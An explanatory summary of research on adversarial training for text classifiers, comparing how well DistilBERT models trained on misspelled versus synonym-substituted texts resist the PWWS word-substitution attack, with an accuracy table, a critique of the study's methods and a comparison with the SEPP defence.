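Training on misspellings gives only partial protection against word replacements. Dyrmishi and colleagues (2022) trained DistilBERT classifiers for one round on ordinary texts and four rounds on altered ones. For the altered texts, they used either DeepWordBug's misspellings, which they call unrealistic, or TextFooler's synonyms, which they call realistic. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy under PWWS, a word-level attack that none of them had trained on.

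| Dataset | Ordinary training | With misspellings | With synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| AG News | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Misspellings produced between a third and just over half as much improvement as synonyms did. Training for 20 rounds instead of five, with four times as many misspelled examples, did not close the gap.

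Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to TextFooler's examples being more spread out in the classifier's internal representation. For positive film reviews, their measure of spread was 72% higher for TextFooler. But the measure adds up distances instead of averaging them, so it also grows with the number of successful examples. Some of the difference may be due to TextFooler succeeding more often.

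The study also doesn't separate realism from the type of edit, because both of its "realistic" attacks replace words and its "unrealistic" one changes letters. The result may mean only that training on one kind of edit helps most against the same kind. The researchers did not test whether training on synonyms protects against misspellings. In their later survey, people suspected most of the texts from both TextFooler and PWWS, so "realistic" is a generous description.

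Other defences appear far more successful. In *SEPP*, Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2021) used PWWS to reduce a convolutional classifier's accuracy on IMDB reviews to 22.9%. Adversarial training raised it to 89.6%. Their own method, which compares the classifier's answer with those of several other models and corrects it when they differ, reached 94.0%.

The figures probably differ mainly because the *SEPP* test used texts made against the original classifier, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked each retrained classifier again. Correctly classifying old adversarial examples is much easier than resisting new ones, so the lower figures are the better guide when an attacker can keep trying.
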